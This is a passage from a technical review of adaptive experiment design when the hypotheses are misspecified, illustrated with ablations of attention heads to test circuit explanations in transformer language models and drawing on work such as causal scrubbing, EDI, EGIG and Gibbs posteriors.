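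The researcher can check whether a mixture would fit, with hypothesis A true of some prompts and hypothesis B true of the rest. Hypothesis A would have to hold for 37.5% of prompts to produce flips on 40% of the ablations of A, but hypothesis A would have to hold for 75% to produce flips on 30% of the ablations of B. With enough runs of each ablation, the researcher would see that no single mixture fits both results.

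### Looking more than once

In an adaptive study, it is natural to repeat the check as results come in. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which describes adaptive experiments on human participants, recommends monitoring the model during data collection.

However, each check is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose hypothesis B were exactly true, and the researcher rejected it whenever the number of flips was so high that its probability fell below 0.05. She would wrongly reject B 4% of the time if she checked once after 20 runs, but 9% of the time if she checked after each of the 20 runs. If she kept running and checking indefinitely, she would eventually reject B.

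A simple correction is to plan a few looks and divide the permitted error among them, for example five looks at 0.01 each. She could also write down an alternative before the study, such as a flip probability of 0.5, and track the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results under the alternative divided by their probability under hypothesis B. If hypothesis B is true, this ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often she looks and even if earlier results determine the next intervention. After 8 flips in 20, the ratio is 338. To reject the whole list, she needs a high ratio against every hypothesis on it, and against hypothesis A the ratio is 2.2 million.

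### Reserving interventions where the hypotheses agree

Data can also agree with a hypothesis because the chosen experiments could never have contradicted it. De Boi and Van Soom (2026), in *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test?*, show how to check for this before collecting any data. For example, if the hypothesis is a straight line and all 40 measurements are at its two ends, moving four to the centre makes a bend detectable.

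They also tried to detect a narrow bump in a curve fitted with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of unknown functions. The existing measurements had a 0.48 chance of detecting it. Adding one measurement where the model was most uncertain raised this to 0.51, while adding one chosen for its power to detect the bump raised it to 0.72. But the analyst had to specify the kind of bump in advance. The calculations also assume a single test and a model whose settings were not estimated from the same data.

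In the three-head example, ablating C serves the same purpose as the measurements in the centre. Its expected information gain (EIG) is zero, so the researcher has to reserve runs for it before the adaptive loop begins. Suppose she ablates C on 10 prompts and the answer flips on 5. Under both hypotheses, the probability of 5 or more flips is about 0.00006, and the average log loss is about 2.20 bits per run, compared with the 0.29 expected if they were right. The odds between the hypotheses do not change, but she now knows that both are badly wrong about C.

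She should also work out what such a test could miss. If she counts 3 or more flips in 10 as a failure, she will raise a false alarm 1.2% of the time when the real flip rate is 5%. She will detect a real rate of 50% with probability 0.95, but a real rate of 15% with probability only 0.18. Even if she sees no flips, the real rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

There are usually many components that every hypothesis ignores. In a model with 144 heads, such as GPT-2 Small, testing the other 141 heads in this way would produce one or two false alarms on average, so she would need to correct for the number of tests. *EvalRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing failures in large pretrained models, applies such a correction across all the tests in a declared set.

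She could use fewer runs by ablating many of these heads at once and dividing the group only if the answer flips too often. But removing a large group does more general damage than removing one head, so the 5% prediction would no longer apply. She would need to estimate a new one, perhaps from random groups of the same size.

### Adding a catch-all hypothesis

Researchers can account for an unknown mechanism in the EIG calculation by adding a catch-all hypothesis. Suppose they give hypotheses A and B a probability of 0.45 each and reserve 0.1 for "something else", which predicts a flip probability of 0.5 for every ablation. For ablating C, this prediction differs from the one A and B share, so the EIG of that ablation rises from 0 to about 0.095 bits.

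The ablations of A and B still have the highest EIG, at 0.48 bits each. But if three ablations of A in a row leave the answer unchanged, the probability of hypothesis B reaches 0.96 and the EIG of another ablation of A or B falls to 0.028 bits. The ablation of C is then the best choice, at 0.040 bits, so the loop starts to test the shared assumption once the original question looks settled.

The weakness is that 0.5 does not follow from any mechanism. The table compares three versions of the catch-all, each with a prior probability of 0.1. The last two columns give each version's odds relative to the leading hypothesis, one after the 20 ablations of A (8 flips) and the other after the colleague's 20 ablations of B (6 flips).

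| Flip probability under the catch-all | EIG of ablating C (bits) | Odds after ablating A | Odds after ablating B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 75 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.017 | 14 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Unknown, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.095 | 30 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

The catch-all comes out ahead in every version after the ablations of A, but after the ablations of B it may finish slightly ahead or slightly behind, depending on the arbitrary choice of version. A researcher who uses a catch-all should therefore try several versions and trust only the conclusions that hold in all of them.

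The catch-all can also lose for the wrong reason. Suppose the researcher ablates ten heads that do almost nothing. The catch-all gives each ablation a 0.5 probability of flipping the answer, so every unchanged answer counts against it. Together, the ten results shift the odds by a factor of 613 in favour of the listed hypotheses, which could hide a serious failure on head C. A better catch-all would match the listed hypotheses' predictions for most interventions and differ on an unknown few, although this requires still more choices. If the catch-all wins, she has reason to look for another mechanism, but the catch-all is too vague to describe one.

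### Searching for experiments that expose a bad model

Catanach and Das propose a criterion for this purpose, which they call Expected Discriminatory Information (EDI). It compares the predictions of the current model with those of a specified alternative:

EDI(d) = Σ p\*(y | d) log₂ [ p\*(y | d) / p(y | d) ], summed over outcomes *y*

Here p\* is the alternative's prediction, and p is the current prediction, averaged over the hypotheses on the list. EDI is the average evidence, in bits, that one experiment would provide against the list if the alternative were true. The comparison uses only predicted data, so the alternative can have quite different variables from the current model. Catanach and Das also define a companion measure, the expected generalized information gain, for limiting the harm from a wrong model rather than detecting one.

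If the alternative is a flip probability of 0.5 everywhere, ablating C has an EDI of 1.20 bits. At the start of the study, ablating A or B has an EDI of zero, because the predictions of hypotheses A and B also average to a flip probability of 0.5. The EDI ranking is therefore the reverse of the original EIG ranking. Once the researcher is almost certain of hypothesis B, ablating A has an EDI of 0.74 bits, because the predicted flip probability is then close to 0.1.

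Unlike the catch-all, EDI does not require a prior probability for the alternative, so it can expose an error that the researcher considers unlikely. However, it may also lead her to use runs to test far-fetched possibilities. She still has to describe the error, and if head C is also irrelevant under her alternative, EDI won't lead her to ablate it.

Catanach and Das demonstrate the criterion on a weight attached to springs. The analyst's model contains one weight, but the real system has a second. A sensor can measure any mixture of the first weight's position and velocity. Measuring velocity alone gives the highest EIG, while measuring a mixture has a lower EIG but is better at revealing the second weight. The stiffness of one spring is unknown, so they average EDI over a range of values. When that spring is very stiff, the model and the real system behave almost identically and EDI becomes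 small. They did not test EDI on neural networks.

### Tests made for circuits

Interpretability researchers have also developed predictive checks. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) works out every swap of activations that a hypothesis permits. In one toy example, the hypothesis is that a component only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, so its activations on inputs that start with 5 and 8 should be interchangeable. A component that is irrelevant under the hypothesis can take its activation from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes many swaps in the same run. It then measures how much of the network's performance remains, where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers.

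Scrubbing under hypothesis A would replace the outputs of heads B and C together, so it would test the shared assumption that EIG ignores.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Two partial versions of their explanation preserved 88% and 84% of the performance, and the full version, which was the most specific, preserved 72%. They also tested a simple account of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, and it preserved 35%. Allowing information to travel along several additional paths raised this to 86%.

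Redwood Research lists several ways a wrong hypothesis can pass scrubbing. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. It can also accept a hypothesis that omits components that suppress another mechanism, because removing their influence improves performance and offsets the hypothesis's errors. The score is an average, so gains on some prompts can cancel losses on others, and comparing results prompt by prompt is safer. A co-author later commented that the method's main contribution was its negative results, and that few people built on it partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that it had worked reasonably well on toy models.

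Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of these tests are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, the scores of the remaining network should have no statistical relation to those of the full model.
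- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to it.

Of the six circuits tested, the two from transformers that implement known programs passed all three tests. The other four came from trained transformers, and none passed the equivalence test. The induction circuit passed the other two tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and for naming a later year, both in GPT-2 Small, failed all three.

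Circuits that failed these tests still had some value. Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random circuits in the same model, and the two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) instead proposes applying the same interpretability method to networks with randomised weights. If an explanation fits those networks just as well, its fit to the trained network is poor evidence that it describes a real mechanism.

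Passing the equivalence or independence test can also be weak evidence for a circuit, because a circuit passes whenever the data fail to reject it. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss a real difference. For example, with 10 prompts and their tolerance of 0.1, a simple equivalence test would have only about a 15% chance of detecting a circuit that outscores the model on 70% of prompts.

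### When the ablation causes the failure

Shi and colleagues patched in activations from similar prompts and found, oddly, that knocking out the complete model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone in both GPT-2 tasks. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Replacing activations also changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a hypothesis can pass or fail because of how the researcher intervened.

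In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often faithfulness scores favour the worse of two circuits. They studied four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI, and ten semi-synthetic networks with known mechanisms. For each circuit, they used 100 prompts to measure faithfulness, defined as how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They used another 100 to measure how often it gave the full model's answer or, in one task, a correct answer. They compared circuits of equal size and counted a misranking when the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the second measure.

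The first experiment swapped components in and out of known circuits, so a search algorithm could not have caused the misrankings. They occurred in all 14 tasks, even when both measures used activations from other prompts. On the later-year task, this procedure misranked 4.4% of the pairs of altered circuits. When the faithfulness score used zero ablation instead, the share rose to 53.4%, and the favoured circuit was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

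They then compared circuits that four discovery algorithms, including ACDC, had produced. On the language-model tasks, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the algorithm. When the score used activations from other prompts, choosing the wrong circuit usually made little difference, with an average loss of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points.

To test whether the altered inputs were responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, faithfulness then ranked the better circuit higher, including on new prompts. Because they tried up to 50 sets of activations per pair, this shows only that some restoration could correct the ranking, and a typical one might not. Their second measure is also limited, because it too relies on replaced activations and because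 a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

A researcher who finds that ablating head C flips half of the answers should therefore repeat the test with a different replacement value. If zero ablation flips 50% and resample ablation flips 5%, the zeros may have disrupted the rest of the network, and C may carry little information about the answer.

### When a misfit is too small to matter

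Almost any hypothesis will fail a check given enough data. Gelman and Shalizi say this is true of every model used in social science, and that a moderate amount of data is often enough. *Robustness, model checking and latent Gaussian models* (2023) treats checking as a way to learn how a model fails, because the analyst already knows that it is wrong.

Suppose ablating head A flipped 12% of answers and hypothesis B predicted 10%. After 10,000 runs the discrepancy would be more than six standard errors, which is unmistakable. But hypothesis B would score only 0.003 bits a run lower than a correct prediction would, and the results would still strongly favour it over hypothesis A. The researcher could ignore this error if she only wanted to know which head to edit.

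She can't ignore the result for C. With 5 flips in 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate is about 19% to 81%, and even the lower end is almost four times the prediction. C's observed rate of 50% is also higher than A's 40% and B's 30%. Ten runs are too few to establish that C matters more than A or B, but the best head to edit may not be on her list.

The criteria for concluding that all the hypotheses are failing are easier to set fairly before seeing the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, set numerical thresholds before the analysis so that nobody could quietly weaken a claim that missed them. It credits this practice with three of its most useful findings. *EvalRx* likewise fixes the minimum effect, the statistical test and the result that would count against a claim before running the test.

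In the example, the researcher might decide that an error of less than 0.1 in a flip rate does not matter. She then needs enough runs to detect an error of 0.1. If she ablates C on 60 prompts and treats 7 or more flips as a failure, she has an 82% chance of detecting a real rate of 15%, and a 3% chance of a false alarm if the real rate is 5%.

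## Choosing interventions without relying only on the hypotheses under test

If the researcher reserves runs for head C by hand, she has to think of C herself, because choosing experiments by expected information gain (EIG) will never lead her to it. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, prove that this can happen with as few as two possible experiments. In their example, the learner's model is that the first experiment returns an unknown number θ plus noise and the second returns zero plus noise. In reality, the second result has a nonzero average. A learner who always picks the experiment expected to give the most information about θ repeats the first one forever and never sees the error, because under the model the second is unrelated to θ. To find the error, the learner needs some information from outside the model being tested.

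### Simulating results from a richer model

The researcher can use one model to choose interventions and another to analyse the results. Overstall and McGree (2019), in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, call the first the designer model. It can be much richer than the second, which here is the short list of mechanisms. To assess an intervention *d*, she simulates results from the designer model, updates the simple hypotheses on each result as if one of them were true, and works out how bad the conclusion would be:

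expected loss(d) = Σ p_D(θ) p_D(y | θ, d) λ(θ, p_F(· | y, d)), summed over answers *θ* and outcomes *y*

Here θ is the true answer to her question, p_D stands for the designer model's probabilities, and p_F(· | y, d) is the posterior she would get from the simple hypotheses. The penalty λ measures how bad that posterior is when the true answer is θ. She runs the intervention with the lowest expected loss. If the two models are the same and λ is the log loss, this is the intervention with the highest EIG.

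Overstall and McGree prove that, when the two models share the quantity of interest, analysing the data with the simple model instead of the designer model can never lower the expected loss under the designer model. But the richer designer model may be too hard to fit, or may not give the kind of answer the experimenter wants. Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree (2025), in *Gibbs optimal design of experiments*, point out that a model used only for design has to be closer to the truth but does not have to be useful for answering the question.

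Suppose the researcher adds a third mechanism, in which all three heads contribute and ablating A, B and C flips the answer with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, respectively. She gives each mechanism a prior probability of one third. The predicted flip probability for ablating C is now (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.5)/3 = 0.2, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The average entropy once the mechanism is known is 0.52 bits, so the EIG is 0.20 bits instead of zero.

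The table also shows what happens if she uses the third mechanism only to simulate results and still analyses them with hypotheses A and B. The question is then which head, A or B, flips more answers when ablated. Under the third mechanism, the answer is A. The penalty is the log loss, which is 1 bit before any runs.

| Intervention | EIG with hypotheses A and B only (bits) | EIG with the third mechanism added (bits) | Fall in expected loss when the analysis uses only A and B (bits) |
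|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.003 |
| Ablate B | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Ablate C | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last column breaks the tie between A and B. Under the third mechanism, ablating A tends to favour the wrong head, which almost cancels its benefit under the other two. Ablating C still has no value. So the researcher should use the last column if she will report A or B regardless of the result, and the middle column if she is willing to conclude that neither is right.

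With the enlarged list, an adaptive study ablates head B first. If the answer doesn't flip, the study ablates head A next. If two ablations of A both flip the answer, the fourth run ablates head C, whose EIG is then 0.118 bits, compared with 0.116 for ablating A again. By this point the probability of hypothesis A is 0.87, and ablating C is the best way to look for evidence against it.

The example favors the designer model because the third mechanism has exactly the real flip probabilities. A researcher who suspected only that A and B share the computation might have assigned flip probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05 to ablating A, B and C, and the EIG of ablating C would still be zero. Like the catch-all hypothesis, a designer model can direct runs to an intervention only if it predicts a different result there from the hypotheses under test.

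### Giving every intervention its own average

The unique-treatment model gives each distinct intervention its own average result and assumes nothing about how the averages are related, so using it doesn't require guessing a mechanism. Overstall and colleagues use it as an example of a model that is good for design but bad for analysis. When an experiment measures a response at several values of *x*, the model allows any average at each value. It is therefore probably closer to the truth than a polynomial, but it does not describe the shape of the relationship.

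For the three heads, the unknowns are their three flip rates. If the researcher considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, one ablation of any head has an EIG of 0.28 bits about that head's rate. After one run, the EIG for that head falls to 0.20 bits, so the loop moves to an untested head. It therefore spreads the runs roughly evenly across the heads, including C, without needing a theory about C.

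The drawback is that she learns nothing about one intervention from the result of another. In GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, the loop would ablate every head once before repeating any. Allowing pairs of heads would add another 10,296 interventions. She would have to restrict the list or assume that some groups of components behave alike, and that assumption could also be wrong.

A unique-treatment model does not always lead to an even spread, however. Overstall and McGree used one to plan 16 runs with three adjustable variables, for an analysis that fitted a polynomial with ten coefficients. The usual design, which maximises the precision of the coefficients, had 16 different settings, while the design chosen with the unique-treatment model had ten and repeated some of them. This second design was 85% efficient under the usual criterion, whereas the usual design was only 7% efficient under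 the criterion based on the unique-treatment model.

Under the designer model, every new setting brings a new, unrelated average, which the polynomial will probably fit badly. A bad fit increases the estimated noise and widens the posterior, so the criterion, which rewards a narrow posterior, favours fewer settings. But a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through any ten averages exactly, so the chosen design could never show that the polynomial was wrong.

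In Overstall and McGree's second example, the design did move towards an even spread. The simple model was a standard curve for the speed of a chemical reaction at different concentrations, with two unknown parameters. The designer model added a smooth random deviation from this curve. They chose 20 concentrations, and the design fell between the usual optimum, which clusters the measurements, and an even spread over the whole range.

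This happened only when the penalty was the squared error of the estimates. When the penalty was the posterior variance, the design was almost the same as the usual one, with an efficiency of 99.9% under the usual criterion. A posterior can be narrow but in the wrong place, and a penalty on its width does not measure that error. In the three-head example, if the penalty were the entropy of the posterior over A and B, ablating A and ablating B would tie again, even if the simulation included the third mechanism.

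### Choosing the missing mechanism and the test together

A researcher may have many ideas about what her list lacks. Ma and colleagues' method considers pairs, each made of one proposed addition to the model and one experiment that could show that the addition is necessary. It scores a pair by how badly the current class of models would fit if the addition were real:

score = min over θ of Σ w(d) D( q(· | d), p(· | θ, d) ), summed over experiments *d*

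Here *q* is the prediction with the addition, *p* is the prediction of the current class with parameters θ, *w* is each experiment's share, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same θ has to fit all the experiments. This score uses the prediction of the current hypothesis that fits best, whereas Expected Discriminatory Information, the criterion for exposing a bad model, uses the average prediction of the current hypotheses.

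This matters when the current class of hypotheses is flexible. Suppose the researcher allows a mixture, in which hypothesis A is true of some share of prompts and hypothesis B of the rest. The mixture can fit the ablations of A or those of B, but not both. When *q* is the third mechanism, splitting runs evenly between the two ablations scores 0.067 bits per run. Ablating C scores 1.20 bits per run, because the mixture predicts a flip rate of 0.05 there whatever the share is. Reaching average evidence of 20 to 1 against the mixture would take about 65 runs split between A and B, but only about four on C.

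Ma and colleagues tested the method on 400 simulated systems that change over time, in which the initial model lacked something such as a saturation effect, an outside force or a dependence on the past. Limited to 32 experiments, it recovered the exact mechanism in 89.5% of cases. A version that used the same statistical test but chose the addition to the model and the experiment separately recovered 79.5%. Running experiments where the current candidates disagreed most recovered 57.75%, and spreading them evenly over the available range recovered 47%.

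In another 200 systems, the missing mechanism was not among the additions the method could propose. The method correctly reported this in 88% of cases and accepted a wrong model in 5.5%. However, it had learned which pairs to try from 2,000 training systems with known mechanisms. For neural networks, such a training set would have to come from networks built or compiled from known programs, and trained networks may fail in other ways.

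### An information gain that can be negative

The researcher can also use a designer model to calculate the Expected Generalized Information Gain (EGIG), the measure that Catanach and Das devised to register harm from an experiment. If p\* stands for the probabilities under the true process and p for those under her own model, then

EGIG(d) = Σ p\*(h, y | d) log₂ [ p(h | y, d) / p(h) ], summed over answers *h* and outcomes *y*

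The fraction is the probability she gives an answer after the run divided by the probability she gave it before. For the true answer, the fraction's logarithm is positive if the update raises the probability and negative if the update lowers it. EIG also uses her own model to average this logarithm, and under that model an update helps on average, so EIG is never negative.

In this example, EGIG is the same calculation as the last column of the table, with each of the three mechanisms treated in turn as the true process. Ablating A scores 0.53 bits if hypothesis A or B is true and −1.05 bits if the third mechanism is true, so the average over the three mechanisms is 0.003 bits. Ablating A becomes harmful on average once the researcher gives the third mechanism a probability above about 0.34. Ablating B is much safer, because its average stays positive until that probability reaches about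 0.84.

Catanach and Das tested how sensitive EGIG was to small errors in a model of an F-16 aircraft, rather than averaging over plausible processes. They wanted to add one sensor that measures a weighted mixture of the aircraft's pitch angle, angle of attack and pitch rate. The real dynamics differed from the model's by small unknown amounts. They calculated EGIG's sensitivity to these amounts for each mixture and looked for designs with low sensitivity and high EIG. Sensitivity varied about fourfold across the designs, and EIG much less, so an engineer could give up a little EIG for a considerably more robust sensor.

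Sensitivity to small errors is less helpful for choosing among the three heads. If the real flip rate for head A or B moves by 0.1, the score of ablating that head changes by 0.32 bits. The score of ablating C stays at zero. By this measure, ablating C is the most robust intervention even though it is useless, which is why Catanach and Das combine sensitivity with EIG. The missing head is also a large error, so a calculation about small errors may not reveal its effect.

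Callahan and Catanach give a more general argument for EGIG by proposing axioms that it satisfies as a criterion that penalises errors in the conclusion. They also derive a second measure that penalises errors in the model itself. The axioms don't determine which true process the researcher should put into the calculation.

### Questions that have an answer even if the model is wrong

EGIG also requires the researcher's model and the true process to contain the same unknown, because the formula uses the probability she gives to that unknown's true value. This is awkward for circuits. If neither hypothesis A nor hypothesis B is true, the question "which circuit is true?" has no correct answer among those she considers, and EGIG is undefined. The example avoids this problem only because its unknown is which of two heads flips more answers when ablated.

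Economists face the same problem. In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) assume that the quantity of interest has a true value even when the statistical model is wrong. They consider this natural for causal effects, such as the average effect of a treatment in a population, which exists regardless of the model used to estimate it. It is less natural for a parameter in a formula for people's preferences, because the parameter has no clear true value if people do not follow the formula.

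"The effect of ablating head A" is a causal effect, so EGIG suits it much better than "the true circuit", but the researcher has to define it carefully. Andrews and colleagues mention experiments in which treating one person affects others. The average outcome without treatment could then mean the outcome when nobody receives the treatment, or when one person goes without it and others receive it at random. Heads that compensate for each other raise the same difficulty. Suppose that ablating A alone flips 40% of answers, ablating B alone flips 30%, and ablating both flips 80%. Then the effect of ablating A is 40 percentage points if B is intact and 50 if B is already ablated. Both effects are valid, so the researcher must specify which one she wants to estimate, along with the prompts and the replacement value.

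To use EGIG in practice, she can keep the circuits to predict effects but state the target as an effect or a comparison of effects. A claim such as "A has a larger effect than B on these prompts, with everything else intact" can be right or wrong even if every circuit on her list is wrong.

### Mixing in random interventions

A simpler protection is to choose some interventions at random. The researcher first chooses a target distribution, which weights each intervention and input by how much it matters to her conclusions. She then draws a fixed share of the runs from it and uses EIG to choose the rest. Ma and colleagues' method also reserves some choices for exploring the whole range of experiments.

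Tang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to draw some runs at random from the target distribution. They prove an upper limit on a wrong model's prediction error that is proportional to the largest ratio between an input's share of the target distribution and its share of the study. If selecting by expected information gain (EIG) leaves out an input that occurs in the target distribution, this ratio is infinite. If 20% of the runs are random draws from the target, the ratio can't exceed five.

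Random runs do much less to correct the posterior. Suppose the three heads are equally important, and EIG breaks the tie between A and B by always ablating A. With 20% random runs, a study of 100 runs has about 87 ablations of A, seven of B and seven of C. Ablations of A still make up far more than two thirds of the runs on A and B, so the posterior strongly favors hypothesis B. More than 75% of the runs would have to be random for the posterior to favor hypothesis A.

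She can reweight the random runs by calculating the average evidence per run for each ablation and combining the averages in the proportions of the target distribution. With equal weights, the result should favour hypothesis A, but half of the weight rests on the seven ablations of B. If the ablations of A flip at about the real rate, three or more flips in those seven are enough to make the reweighted evidence favour hypothesis B, which will happen about 35% of the time. If she already knows that B matters, she should set a minimum number of runs for it.

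Random runs are also slow to find a single neglected component in a larger network. Twenty random ablations of single heads in GPT-2 Small have only a 13% chance of including a given head.

### Combining three requirements in one criterion

Tang and colleagues build representativeness into the criterion itself. Their first version, called R-I for "representative and informative", is

R-I(d) = EIG(d) × [ 1 − λ M(S ∪ {d}) / M(S) ]

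S is the set of inputs chosen so far, and M measures how far a set of inputs is from the target distribution. For M, Tang and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two samples. If adding *d* brings S closer to the target, the fraction is below one and *d* gets a higher score. The constant λ sets how much the fraction affects the score.

The second version, R-IDeA, also uses the last term of Tang and colleagues' three-part formula for prediction error, which shows whether the learning error and the error of the best available function reinforce or offset each other. They want to measure at inputs where these errors currently reinforce each other, because new data there should reduce the prediction error, an effect they call de-amplification.

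To find such inputs, the analyst would need the true function f\* and the best function in the class, f̄, and she knows neither. Tang and colleagues train a substitute, *g*, in place of f̄. It has to fit the results so far, but it pays a penalty wherever it comes within a distance τ of the current predictions f̂. The full criterion is then

R-IDeA(d) = R-I(d) × S( ( |f̂(d) − g(d)| − τ ) / κ )

Here S is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, and κ controls how gradually it rises. Tang and colleagues set κ to 1. An input scores well if the current predictions and the substitute differ by more than τ. This measure is indirect because we can't tell from the size of the difference whether the two errors are in the same direction.

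Tang and colleagues compared R-IDeA with R-I, ordinary EIG and random selection in three simulated problems, each with a misspecified model. In one, the model was a straight line but the true curve was quadratic. R-I predicted better than EIG and random selection, and R-IDeA predicted best. R-IDeA did about as well as a version that used the real f̄, so the substitute was good enough in this problem. R-IDeA also had the lowest error in the other two problems, which were locating sources of sound from the strength of their signals and choosing when to take blood samples to learn how a body processes a drug.

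In these last two problems, though, R-IDeA chose inputs further from the target distribution than any other method did, so representativeness can't explain its success there. Tang and colleagues credit de-amplification. They also note that the three requirements are not independent, so tuning one constant changes the effect of the others.

R-IDeA did much worse in a later comparison. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* tested it with the original code and recommended settings, again on a drug problem with blood samples. When the model was misspecified, R-IDeA's error was so much higher than the other methods' that the paper left it off the main plot. The paper's own method uses Gibbs updating, which replaces the likelihood with a loss function.

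The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the later paper kept the right equations for the drug and made the noise wrong, either by contaminating about half of the observations with outliers or by changing the size of the random errors. Each study had only five blood samples, so a single outlier could greatly change the substitute function that R-IDeA fits to the results so far. The error measures also differed, since Tang and colleagues used squared error and the later paper compared the whole predicted distribution with the real one. Still, the reversal shows that R-IDeA's advantage depends on the kind of misspecification, which a researcher seldom knows in advance.

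Neither paper tested a neural network, and in the three-head example their criteria have a problem that doesn't arise in regression. Both criteria multiply EIG by another quantity, and ablating C has an EIG of zero under hypotheses A and B, so its score is zero however representative it would be. Tang and colleagues allow other measures in place of EIG, so the researcher could use the EIG from the enlarged list or the unique-treatment model, which are both positive for C.

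### What the target distribution should be for a network

In Tang and colleagues' problems, the target is the distribution of inputs on which someone will need predictions. A network study has no natural target, because nobody ablates heads in ordinary use, so the researcher has to choose one. In the example, this choice determines which hypothesis fits best.

The purpose question is the best place to start. If she wants to know which head to edit, the target should consist of the edits she might make, applied to the prompts where she wants them to work. That includes edits to C if she would consider them. Ablations she would never use as edits need only enough runs to check the assumptions behind the comparison.

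A claim that a circuit describes the whole computation needs a wider target that includes the components outside the circuit and some combinations of components. Equal probabilities are a poor choice for this target. If every head in GPT-2 Small were equally likely, heads A, B and C would together get about 2% of the runs, and most of the rest would probably go to heads with little effect, where almost any hypothesis predicts well. If every set of heads were equally likely, nearly all the runs would ablate between 60 and 84 heads at once. That would probably damage the network so badly that the runs would provide little evidence about the circuit.

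She would do better to divide the interventions into groups and give each group a share of the weight. For example, she could give 40% to single heads that some hypothesis names, 30% to single heads that none of them names, and 30% to pairs. These shares are a judgement, and other researchers could reasonably choose differently. She can repeat the analysis with different weights if every group has enough runs. If hypothesis A fits best under all the weights she considers reasonable, the choice of weights matters little. If the best-fitting hypothesis changes, she should report the weights at which it does, as with the two-thirds boundary between A and B.

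The prompts need to be chosen carefully too. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit can work on one version of a task and fail on another, so an experiment that targets a single sentence template supports conclusions about that template only. Prompts from ordinary text would better represent how people use the model, but most would not involve the behaviour being studied. The experimenter could draw from the ordinary prompts that do involve it and keep the different forms in roughly their natural proportions, with extra runs for any rare form on which a wrong answer would be harmful.

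## Updating beliefs cautiously and planning for the worst case

A richer model and a share of random runs both add something to the researcher's hypotheses. She can also keep the hypotheses as they are and trust them less. Tempering is the simplest way to do this. Before applying Bayes' rule, she raises the likelihood to a power α between zero and one, so that each result moves her beliefs less:

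p(h | y, d) ∝ p(h) p(y | h, d)^α

The symbol ∝ means that she then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A power of one gives the ordinary posterior, and a power of zero leaves the prior unchanged.

With a power of 0.5, a flip after ablating head A multiplies the odds for hypothesis A by 3 instead of 9. The first researcher's 20 ablations of A, with 8 flips, then give odds of 81 to 1 for hypothesis B, down from 6,561 to 1. Her colleague's 20 ablations of B give odds of 6,561 to 1 for hypothesis A, down from 43 million to 1. Both are less certain, but they still disagree. If the first researcher ran 20 more prompts with the same share of flips, her tempered odds would return to 6,561 to 1, so a power of 0.5 only doubles the number of runs needed to reach a given level of false certainty. The favored hypothesis still switches from A to B when the share of ablations that are of A rises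 above two thirds, because tempering shrinks the evidence from both ablations by the same factor.

Tempering does help when the evidence favours the right hypothesis on average but the predictions are overconfident. Suppose again that hypothesis A counts as right because it fits better when A and B get equal shares. Ablating B once then gives an average gain of −0.10 bits with ordinary updating and +0.11 bits with a power of 0.5. For one ablation of A, the average gain improves from −1.05 to −0.37 bits, but no positive power can raise it above zero because ablating A favours the wrong hypothesis on average.

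### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Tempering is a special case of a more general update, the Gibbs posterior. Here the researcher replaces the log-likelihood with a loss ℓ, a number that measures how badly a hypothesis did on a result:

p(h | y, d) ∝ p(h) exp( −w ℓ(h, y, d) )

If the loss is −log p(y | h, d), using natural logarithms, *w* = 1 gives Bayes' rule and any smaller *w* gives tempering. Other losses don't require a probability for every outcome. For example, a researcher who measures logit differences could use the squared distance between predicted and observed values without specifying how the noise is distributed.

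The choice of loss also determines what the study estimates. Overstall and colleagues describe the target of the Gibbs posterior as the parameter values with the smallest expected loss under the true process. A researcher who dislikes the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a measure of closeness can therefore choose another. But the expected loss is an average over the interventions in the study, so the target depends on the design. Overstall and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence can seem unattractive and leave the issue to future work.

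In the three-head example, changing the loss does not change which hypothesis wins. With squared error, ablating A favours hypothesis B by 0.16 on average and ablating B favours hypothesis A by 0.32, so the boundary is still at two thirds. She could instead weight each run in the loss so that the weighted shares match her target distribution. She could apply the same reweighting to the random runs in a mixed study.

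### Why the learning rate is hard to set

The learning rate *w* is what Overstall and colleagues call the calibration weight. If it is close to zero, the posterior stays close to the prior. If it is very large, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on the hypothesis with the smallest loss so far. With a squared-error loss, the researcher has to choose *w* even if she trusts her hypotheses completely, because the loss doesn't determine how strongly an error of 0.8 should count against a hypothesis.

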